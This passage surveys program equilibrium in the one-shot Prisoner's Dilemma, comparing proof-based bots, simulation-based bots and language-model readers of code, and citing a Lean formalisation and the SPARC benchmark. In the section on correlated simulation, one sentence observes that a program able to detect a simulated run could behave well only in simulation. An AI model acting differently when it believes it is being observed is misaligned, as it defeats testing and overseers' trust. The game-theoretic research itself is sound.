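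Some predictions would instead make themselves false. The post's example is ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If it could prove that it cooperates with its copy, it would defect, and its proof system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't prove falsehoods, so ContrarianBot finds no proof and cooperates with its copy, although the system can't prove that it will.

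Critch and colleagues suggest that the results may carry over to human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, though each would turn hostile if it became confident that the other would. If they opened their records to each other, they could both turn hostile, like two copies of CUPOD. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. Applying the results to institutions is a conjecture, since organisations don't search through formal proofs. The theorem requires agents that can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much computation such derivations take, abilities that Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have.

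The agents can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. In a variant of DUPOC, each program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When *k* is large and *q* is at least 0.5, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% if *q* is 0.9.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

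Earlier work studied the same idea without a length limit. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. No computer could run FairBot, because its search would never end if there were no proof, but leaving out the limit makes the logic much tidier.

The two programs don't need the same text to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob each write their own version of FairBot. Let *A* be "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and *B* be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". Alice's program cooperates if *B* has a proof (□*B* → *A*), and Bob's cooperates if *A* has a proof (□*A* → *B*). A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each half, which would make both programs cooperate. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then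 "*A* and *B*" is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic also proves "*A* and *B*" itself.

The extra space that made two CliqueBots defect against each other therefore doesn't stop two FairBots from cooperating. Versions of FairBot cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems share a core strong enough for Löb's argument. LaVictoire and colleagues note that one version's proof system could even include the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent while the other's includes the axiom that it is inconsistent.

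Critch proved a similar result for programs that limit their search for a proof. It covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they can prove, within their limit, that the other will cooperate. Each program's limit increases with the length of the other's code. If both limits are large enough, the two programs cooperate, even if their limits differ.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, and defend that view with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. If the person cared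 about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- **The cooperation test:** Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **The DefectBot test:** a stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

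PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Each result below gives the row program's action first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so no sound system can prove that it defects against DefectBot. This doesn't require PA+1, since CooperateBot would also fail the test with ordinary Peano Arithmetic.

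PrudentBot needs the stronger system to recognise programs it should cooperate with. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it cannot prove about itself. PA+1 has that fact as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot. If both of PrudentBot's tests used ordinary Peano Arithmetic, FairBot and PrudentBot would fail the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot would no longer cooperate even with its own copy. *Comparing Payor &amp; Löb* raises this sensitivity as a general complaint about cooperation through Löb's theorem, since the choice between two trustworthy proof systems should hardly matter but can determine whether programs cooperate.

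Barasz and colleagues prove that a simpler program cannot do the same if it bases its action only on what it can prove about the opponent's action towards it, and not on how the opponent treats a third party. Any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because once FairBot's cooperation is provable, the program cannot distinguish the two opponents.

PrudentBot is not the best possible program either. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. For any program of this type, some other opponents are too complicated to predict. Barasz and colleagues therefore doubt that there is a useful definition of an optimal program, though they don't rule one out.

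### A machine-checked theory

Programs with no limits on computation are easier to predict than programs with limits. The outcome between two unlimited programs, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, depends only on the logical formulas that describe them. Two members of Barasz's team wrote software that calculates this outcome fast enough for tournaments between dozens of such programs, even though none of the programs could actually run.

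Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to also hold for programs with suitable length limits. Critch and colleagues were less sure in 2022. They left open the outcomes of several simple pairings, including DUPOC against CUPOD, and asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists.

Duclaux and colleagues settled some of these questions with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents wrote most of the code. More than half of it, about 96,000 lines, supports a single fact that Critch's theorem depends on, which is that the proof system can verify its own proofs with further proofs of reasonable length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verifying proof grows in proportion to the length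 of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies the limit only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

The solution for DUPOC against CUPOD uses a symmetry between the two programs. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from this symmetry but found a gap in it, because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms assign the numbers 0 and 1 to the two actions without specifying which gets which, so exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

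So DUPOC's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, but DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Both searches must therefore fail, and the outcome is (D, C) for every *k*. DUPOC defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues had guessed this outcome, and Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for their proof system.

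They also found an error in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had defined DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and had left it as an easy exercise to show that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. But DIMCID defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, so "DIMCID cooperates" is false and the statement it proved is true, whatever the opponent does. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists. Intuition is a poor guide to these games, since even specialists misjudged how a program of a few lines would play against an opponent that ignores its input.

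### Proving that a search fails

Löb's theorem works when finding a proof makes the proved statement true. It is less helpful when a program cooperates because its search has failed, as CUPOD does against DUPOC. To cooperate with such a program, DUPOC must prove, within its own limit, that the other program's search finds nothing, which is different from failing to find a proof itself.

Duclaux and colleagues show that such certificates of failure can't always fit within the limit of the search that failed. Their argument uses a program that looks for a proof of its own defection and then does the opposite:

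```
def AntiBot(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot(AntiBot) == D"):
        return C
    return D
```

When a search for proofs of at most *k* characters fails, it isn't always possible to certify the failure and the action that follows from it in at most *k* characters. AntiBot playing against its copy is a counterexample. Suppose its search succeeds, so that it finds a proof that the copy defects. AntiBot then cooperates, and so does the copy, because it runs the same program. A sound system can't prove something false, so the search must fail and AntiBot defects. A certificate of at most *k* characters would prove that AntiBot defects, but the search would have found that proof.

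One can always check a finite search by going through every string, but writing out that check may take vastly more than *k* characters. For several pairings, the outcome depends on whether a much shorter certificate exists. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the more general question of how long a proof the system needs to show that no proof of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length must grow at least as fast as some small power of *n*, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether a length of about *n* is enough.

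They studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy. They determined the outcome of 69 and traced the other nine to this question. In one of the nine, DUPOC plays a program that cooperates with every program except CUPOD. DUPOC's opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CUPOD, finds none, and cooperates. If DUPOC can prove within its limit that the search fails, both cooperate. Otherwise DUPOC defects and exploits its opponent's cooperation.

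PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty once it has a limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that a bounded version exists by defining one. It still defects against CooperateBot and can't be exploited. But to pass the DefectBot test, its copy must provably defect against DefectBot, and the copy does so only because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PA+1 solved this for the unlimited PrudentBot by adding an axiom. In the bounded version, the proof also has to fit within *k*. Nobody knows whether it does, so nobody knows whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate.

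### The cost of looking for a proof

A program that searches for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues' sample code uses 100 different characters, so there are 10²⁰ possible strings of ten characters. Checking them all at a billion strings a second would take more than 3,000 years, and even a proof that DefectBot defects is longer than ten characters.

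The theorems show that two copies of DUPOC cooperate when *k* is large enough, but nobody has calculated how large it must be. Levine lists this calculation as an open problem and suggests starting with an experiment that records the smallest limit at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, so they established their outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running the searches. Asked whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas, Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet", partly because the computation could be enormous.

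Critch and colleagues reply that a program doesn't have to search alphabetically. The bounded theorem holds for any order, so the programmers could put the proof of mutual cooperation first on the list. Two copies of DUPOC would then find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. For less convenient cases, Critch and colleagues propose the kinds of shortcuts that existing proof software uses. They conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with such shortcuts could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

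Putting the right proof first works well for programmers who know roughly what their program will face. But it requires them to anticipate the opponent, and the main advantage of proof search over CliqueBot was that it removed this requirement. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between search speed and how much the two programs may differ.

A better order also doesn't shorten searches that fail. Against DefectBot, DUPOC tries every string within its limit before it defects. If it gave up earlier, it would still be impossible to exploit, because it would cooperate only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates. But the argument for mutual cooperation assumes that DUPOC finds such a proof whenever one exists within the limit, and a search that gives up early may miss one.

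There are more practical ways of reasoning about code. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points to Mayhem, an automated hacking system that won a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mayhem builds a formal model of a program and traces the possible paths from its input to its output, without needing the source code. This is encouraging, but Mayhem looked for security flaws and didn't have to predict a program that was analysing Mayhem at the same time.

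Shorter proofs would help too. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor and estimates that the resulting proofs are about three times as efficient. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma for a group of agents. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma is:

> If the proof system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, it also proves *x*.

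The inner part, □*x* → *x*, means that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma's premise is that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy.

If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is also a proof that it is trustworthy, because a group that cooperates also cooperates when there is a proof that it does. So, by the premise, a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, which means that the group is trustworthy. This reasoning is itself a proof of trustworthiness, so by the premise the group cooperates. No step needs a sentence that refers to itself. However, unlike DUPOC, the programs must respond to proofs of trustworthiness. A threefold saving is also small compared with an exponential search.

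### Cooperation that no one can prove

DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can prove within its limit. If Bob submits a long, complicated program that would cooperate, DUPOC may find no proof and defect, leaving Bob with 0.

Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage. Designers who expect their programs to meet DUPOC have a reason to make them legible, meaning that others can easily verify what they will do. DUPOC also cooperates with programs that reward legible cooperation, so a few copies could in principle move a population towards legible code. Their paper also leaves open whether and when this happens.

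The advantage depends on designers being able to choose a legible program. Some useful programs may have no legible version, and no method can predict every program. Trained neural networks are especially hard to prove things about. Against illegible opponents, DUPOC protects its player from exploitation but misses cooperation that both sides would have wanted. Better search doesn't fully solve this, since the proof may be too long or may not exist. CUPOD is only a few lines long, but it is illegible in this sense. It cooperates with DUPOC whatever the limit on proof length, yet DUPOC never finds a proof of this within the limit.

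One problem is that DUPOC treats an opponent it can't analyse exactly like one that is certain to defect. Levine suggests using logical induction to assign degrees of confidence instead. A logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, much like a probability, and revises the prices as new proofs come in. It sets them so that no trader with limited computing time and limited losses could make unlimited profits by betting against them. An agent could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" as an estimate to act on before any proof appeared. But if it cooperated only because the price was high, it would lose DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation.

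## Running the other program

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Alice's program can run Bob's code, with itself as the input, and copy whatever comes out:

```
def Copycat(opp):
    return opp(Copycat)
```

Copycat doesn't have to prove anything about Bob's program or interpret its code. If Bob knows that Alice has submitted Copycat, his best option is to submit a program that cooperates, because he gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

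But if Bob submits Copycat as well, neither program ever finishes. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on forever. Two copies of DUPOC avoid this loop because a proof can skip steps that a run has to carry out. The loop requires two simulators, so it can't arise in games where only one player can run the other, for instance by paying a fee.

### A small chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld breaks the loop by having the program sometimes cooperate without running anything. The result is εGroundedFairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability:

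```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opp):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    return opp(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

`random()` draws a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Alice's program might then run as follows:

| Program | Number drawn | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 0.62 | Runs Bob's program | C |
| Bob's, run by the program above | 0.35 | Runs Alice's program | C |
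| Alice's, run by the program above | 0.88 | Runs Bob's program | C |
| Bob's, run by the program above | 0.04 | Cooperates outright | C |

The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that answer, so Alice plays C. Every chain that ends must end this way, because a program that doesn't run another always cooperates. Bob's real program draws its own numbers and goes through a separate chain, which also ends in C.

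A chain can be any length, but the probability that it contains more than *n* programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, about one chain in 200 goes past 50 programs and one in 38,000 goes past 100. The average length *L* satisfies *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, because the first program always runs and, with probability 1 − ε, starts another chain with the same average length. This gives *L* = 1/ε, or 10 programs for each player when ε = 0.1.

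Only one of the two programs needs the random exit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows one player's ε to be zero, which makes that player's program Copycat.

### How large ε can be

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Alice's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. Bob averages 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is 1.4 when ε = 0.1. Constant defection would earn him more than 3 only if ε were above one half.

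Occasional defection is more tempting. Suppose Bob's program defects with a small probability *q*. When Alice's program runs it, that run draws different random numbers from Bob's real program, so one may defect while the other cooperates. If *q* is small, they almost never defect together. Bob therefore gains 5 − 3 with probability of about *q*, when he defects and Alice cooperates. He loses 3 − 0 with probability of about (1 − ε)*q*, when Alice's program copies a defection and Bob's real program cooperates. Defecting doesn't pay if

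(1 − ε)(3 − 0) ≥ 5 − 3,

which means that ε can be at most 1/3. Bob's exact average payoff is 3 + [2 − 3(1 − ε)]*q* − (1 − ε)*q*². When ε is 1/3 or less, any positive *q* brings this below 3, so cooperating is Bob's best response and two copies of the program form an equilibrium. With ε = 0.4, Bob could defect one time in six and average slightly more than 3.

The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which makes defection less attractive and raises the limit to 2/3.

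### Imaginary rounds

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the table above, the bottom row corresponds to the first round, and each program further up responds to the move below it. Alice's real move is the fourth round. The first three rounds never take place, so nobody receives payoffs for them.

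Oesterheld used this correspondence to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once. The general program, εGroundedπBot, uses a rule π in place of tit for tat. With probability ε it makes the rule's opening move, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and applies the rule to the output. In games with many degrees of cooperation, for example, the rule could be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent did.

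*Robust program equilibrium* proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies, including their weaknesses. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector because it cooperates in the first round. Similarly, εGroundedFairBot averages 1 − ε against DefectBot, while DefectBot averages 1 + 4ε (0.9 against 1.4 when ε = 0.1), a weakness that DUPOC does not share.

The rule π can only use the opponent's last move. This excludes grim trigger, which needs the whole history because it defects forever after a single defection. It also excludes "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats or changes its own last move depending on what the opponent did. To recover the missing moves, a program would have to run more than one other program, and then the chain of simulations may never end.

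### Why a third player breaks the method

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to run both opponents unless it stops at once. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε = 0.1, the expected number of runs grows by a factor of 1.8 at each level and reaches about 357 at the tenth.

The process may still end by chance. If *x* is the probability that it ends, then *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*², because the program either stops at once or needs both of its runs to end. For ε = 0.1 the solution is 1/9, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, these programs can fail to halt whenever each one starts more than one run on average. An ε above one half would prevent this, but the program would then act without running its opponents more than half the time, so it would hardly respond to them.

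Sometimes a single run is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points. A program can pick one of the other players at random, run that player's program and copy the result. This sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because the only punishment, defecting, hurts everyone else equally.

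A different game from the same paper requires more precise punishment. Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Alice can leave them alone or fine one of them, which moves 3 points from that player to the other. If nobody defects, everyone gets 6. If only Bob defects and nobody punishes him, he gets 11, a gain of 5. Deterring him takes both Alice's fine and a defection by Carol, which together lower his score by 6.

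Suppose Alice's program runs Carol's program and sees it defect. Carol's program may have defected without provocation, or it may have run Bob's program, seen it defect and retaliated. Alice can't tell which from a single run. If she fines Carol for retaliating, she gives 3 points to Bob, whose program provoked the retaliation. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of whom to run, and how often, solves this problem for programs of this kind.

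### Stopping all the runs together

The runs multiply because each one stops only when its own random draw allows it. Cooper and colleagues make them all depend on the same draw. In their version, each program receives an endless list of random numbers as part of its input, instead of drawing them as it runs, and all the players receive the same list. A program that runs another program can choose which list to pass to it.

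Their program, the correlated εGroundedπBot, works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers on the list come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*. If ε = 0.1 and the list starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04, then *T* = 3.
2. If *T* is 0, make the opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the list with its first number removed. Do the same with the first two numbers removed, and so on up to the first *T*.
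4. Treat the results as the history of *T* earlier rounds, and use the rule π to choose a move in response.

Removing the first number from the example leaves 0.35, 0.88, 0.04, for which *T* is 2. Programs that receive this shorter list have one fewer level below them, and those that receive the list starting with 0.04 stop immediately. There can be many branches, but none is deeper than *T*.

The history contains every player's moves in order, so Alice's program can fine whoever defected first or play grim trigger. The shortened list doesn't reveal how many rounds will follow, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. A program that could detect a simulated run in some other way could behave well only in simulation.

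With this method, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for any number of players. Their programs can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets strictly more than its threat point and ε is small enough. This goes further than Tennenholtz's version in one respect, because the shared list also works as a shared coin flip. Two people who want to meet but prefer different places can pick one of the places at random and always end up together.

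The method is slow if the programs repeat work. With three players and *T* = 9, the average for ε = 0.1, Alice's program would lead to 262,144 runs, including its own. Only 28 of them are different, three for each of the nine earlier rounds plus Alice's real run. For small ε, the average running time is infinite even though the programs always finish. Storing each result and reusing it makes the average finite. If the rules π are quick to apply, the average running time then grows only as a power of 1/ε.

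The new method also requires the players to agree on a public source of random numbers and a way of turning it into a stopping rule. Filan pointed out that there are many of each, and Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer simulate a single repeated game and their behavior becomes harder to predict.

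The programs must also discourage private randomness. Each player has a second, private list of random numbers. If a program uses this list during a run, the simulator receives a marker instead of an action, and the rule π can punish this. Filan thought players might not expect punishment for using their own random numbers. Oesterheld replied that it depends on the game. If a thief picks one of 20 targets at random and the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one, private randomness is a threat. In other games it may be harmless and need no punishment.

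### What the players lose without a shared list

If no shared list exists, each program can use its private list and pass that to the programs it runs. The programs still halt, but each player now simulates a different history. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a player called Alice who sometimes defects. One opponent simulates a history in which everyone catches Alice defecting and punishes her together, while the other simulates one in which she cooperates, so only the first actually punishes her.

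Cooper and colleagues use a game between pirates to show that this can make cooperation impossible. Three pirates, Alice, Bob and Carol, have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves any cooperators with nothing. At most two pirates can succeed at this, and Alice has first priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9. Bob and Carol can therefore keep Alice's share below 10 only by hiring lawyers at the same time.

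Suppose Alice's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on the number in her list just after the first one below ε. Bob's program runs hers on Bob's list. However many earlier rounds it simulates, it reaches the same number each time, so Bob sees her defect in all of them or in none. Bob and Carol each catch her with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what Alice really does, so the probability that both hire lawyers is only 9/16. Alice averages 10.75, which is better than cooperating, and no other punishment brings her down to 10.

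Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, however they run it. They assume that no program punishes another by never halting. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, could sustain full cooperation, although comparing texts is less robust than running code.

In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, all payoffs above the threat points that are feasible without a shared coin are again attainable. The game with Alice's fines is an example. If Bob defects with probability *q*, he gains 5*q* and loses at least 6(1 − ε)*q* on average, so he loses overall by defecting when ε is below 1/6. It makes no difference whether Alice and Carol punish him at the same time, because the two penalties add up.

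### Running compared with proving

The main advantage of running a program, as Cooper and colleagues note, is that it works even if nobody can interpret the program. A large neural network still produces an output when it runs, even if its behavior is hard to prove anything about. Duclaux and colleagues describe a finished simulation as a proof of what the program does. Running a simple opponent also takes far less computation than DUPOC's search.

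Running the other program is still wasteful in some cases. Filan objected that two copies of εGroundedFairBot run each other for longer as ε gets smaller, without producing any new information, whereas a suitable proof of cooperation settles the matter once. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a partial remedy. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already look for shortcuts. A compiler could detect that the opponent is another εGroundedFairBot and that the chain can only return C, and have the program cooperate immediately. This would need a few specific checks instead of a general search for proofs.

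Cooperation can also fail when an opponent has little time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It would cooperate with εGroundedFairBot if the chain of simulations finished in time. A reader of the post proposed giving the top program a fixed number of computing steps to divide among the programs it runs.

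The post also describes programs meant to avoid nested runs altogether. The first runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This takes only two calls against εGroundedFairBot, but an opponent can check whether it is facing CooperateBot and cooperate only then. The next version edits the opponent's code so that every call that checks what the tester will do returns C, and then checks whether the edited program can still defect. When this version faces its own copy, both defect, because the copy contains no such call to replace and the analysis can't determine what it will do.

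Running an opponent's program once also gives only one sample of its behavior if it acts at random. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this problem with a game of trust. Alice has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob can then keep all of it or return $4. Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's once and sends the money if that run returns $4. If Bob's program keeps everything with probability *q*, Bob averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). At *q* = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always returning $4.

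If Alice's program runs Bob's twice, with independent random numbers, and requires both runs to be fair, Bob's average payoff becomes (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never above $2. Alice can take two samples because Bob's program in this equilibrium returns the money without running any other program. If it ran hers, independent samples would make the number of runs multiply again.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

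Since εGroundedFairBot copies its opponent, it also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues made the same complaint about FairBot. When Filan raised it, Oesterheld answered that it isn't obvious how bad this is, because it depends on who wrote the opponent. It is safe to exploit a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, but a program that looks like CooperateBot may be part of a strategy if its author knows the theory.

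Oesterheld's example is a player who chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs. CooperateBot is at the bottom. The next program up cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the one above it only if the opponent cooperates with that program, and so on. If Alice's program defects against CooperateBot, it gains 2 points when Bob has submitted CooperateBot, but the next program up will defect against Alice's program.

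The calculation can be the same as for εGroundedFairBot. Suppose Bob picks the bottom program with probability ε, and each further program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it. If Alice's program defects against one level, it gains 2 at that level and loses 3 at the next. Defecting doesn't raise its expected payoff if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can again be at most 1/3.

This is a good reason to cooperate with CooperateBot if such hierarchies are common. Filan replied that people submit bad programs in real tournaments, and Oesterheld agreed that an entrant should mostly try to exploit them. He guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful and that very few belong to a hierarchy like this one.

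Exploiting CooperateBot without disrupting cooperation with other programs is also difficult. Alice's program would need to find out whether Bob's would still cooperate if hers defected. A player in a repeated game can test this by defecting once, but in a program game Bob's program reads Alice's code and may respond differently to a version that defects. A programmer can add a check for opponents that never use their input, but Oesterheld considers such checks a trick rather than a solution.

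### Whether provers and simulators cooperate

Alice may prefer proofs while Bob prefers simulation. Oesterheld proved that they can still cooperate if Alice submits DUPOC and Bob submits εGroundedFairBot. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and Bob's program cooperates too, either outright or by copying DUPOC. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both players cooperate and get 3.

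Another program, CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), does not rely on Löb's theorem. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against εGroundedFairBot, this follows immediately from the code, because that program either cooperates outright or copies what CIMCIC does.

εGroundedFairBot fails PrudentBot's original test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that an opponent passes if it provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε = 0.1. With a stricter test, PrudentBot defects. CliqueBot still defects against all of them because their texts differ from its own.

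These proofs don't account for the limit on DUPOC's search, which is a problem in practice. With ε = 0.1, Bob's program runs DUPOC nine times out of ten and has to wait for its search to finish. DUPOC doesn't run any other program, so the chain is short, but that one run could still take longer than any realistic deadline. This pairing would be much more practical if DUPOC tried the most likely proofs first.

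Cooperation is also uncertain with some other simulators. Duclaux and colleagues studied one called DBot, which in their reported pairings cooperates with every program that defects against DefectBot and with no others. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, but to prove that DBot will cooperate, DUPOC has to prove that its own search finds nothing when it faces DefectBot. It is not known whether a proof of this fits within DUPOC's limit, and the same open question about failed searches leaves the outcome between two bounded PrudentBots undecided. If the proof fits, DUPOC and DBot cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC exploits DBot.

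## Language models as readers of code

Programmers often find out what a short program does by reading it. They follow the main steps, recognise a familiar pattern and form an opinion, without proving anything and often without running the code. Large language models can now do this too, so Alice could submit a program that asks one for its opinion of Bob's:

```
def ReaderBot(opp):
    answer = ask_model("Will this program cooperate with ReaderBot?",
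                       opp, my_source)
    if answer == "yes":
        return C
    return D
```

`ask_model` sends the question and both programs' texts to a language model and returns the model's answer. ReaderBot is a simplified illustration, but *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) suggests that a practical entrant in a program game today would submit something like it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a language model used this way an "approximate interpreter". The model estimates what a program's instructions would do, whereas an ordinary interpreter carries them out exactly.

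Reading code with a language model is fast and cheap, unlike DUPOC's alphabetical search. In experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, a model call typically took between a few seconds and a minute, and all the calls cost less than $50 in total.

ReaderBot also finishes when it plays its own copy, because a language model writes a limited amount of text and then stops. But the model has to guess what it will answer when the copy queries it about ReaderBot. Either answer is correct if the model gives it both times, since two "yes" answers make both programs cooperate and two "no" answers make both defect. Löb's theorem shows that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, but no theorem determines what two copies of ReaderBot do.

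### Predicting 239 strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark called SPARC to measure how well language models predict what programs will do. It contains 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public research library. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them act partly at random. For each one, the model predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

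A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without working out what the code does. The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. In one, they removed the comments and replaced the names of classes (the units that define each strategy) with meaningless labels. In the other, they also scrambled the names of functions and variables.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
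|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best model, o4-mini, scored only about four points lower without the names, so it must have got most of its answers from the structure of the code. Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss when it had to answer immediately, and nearly twice as well when it could work through the program first. Reading code well seems to involve something like tracing roughly what the program does, step by step.

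The models were significantly less accurate on programs that act at random. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader could not be sure what such a program will do. For example, a program that defects with 10% probability each round has a 35% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

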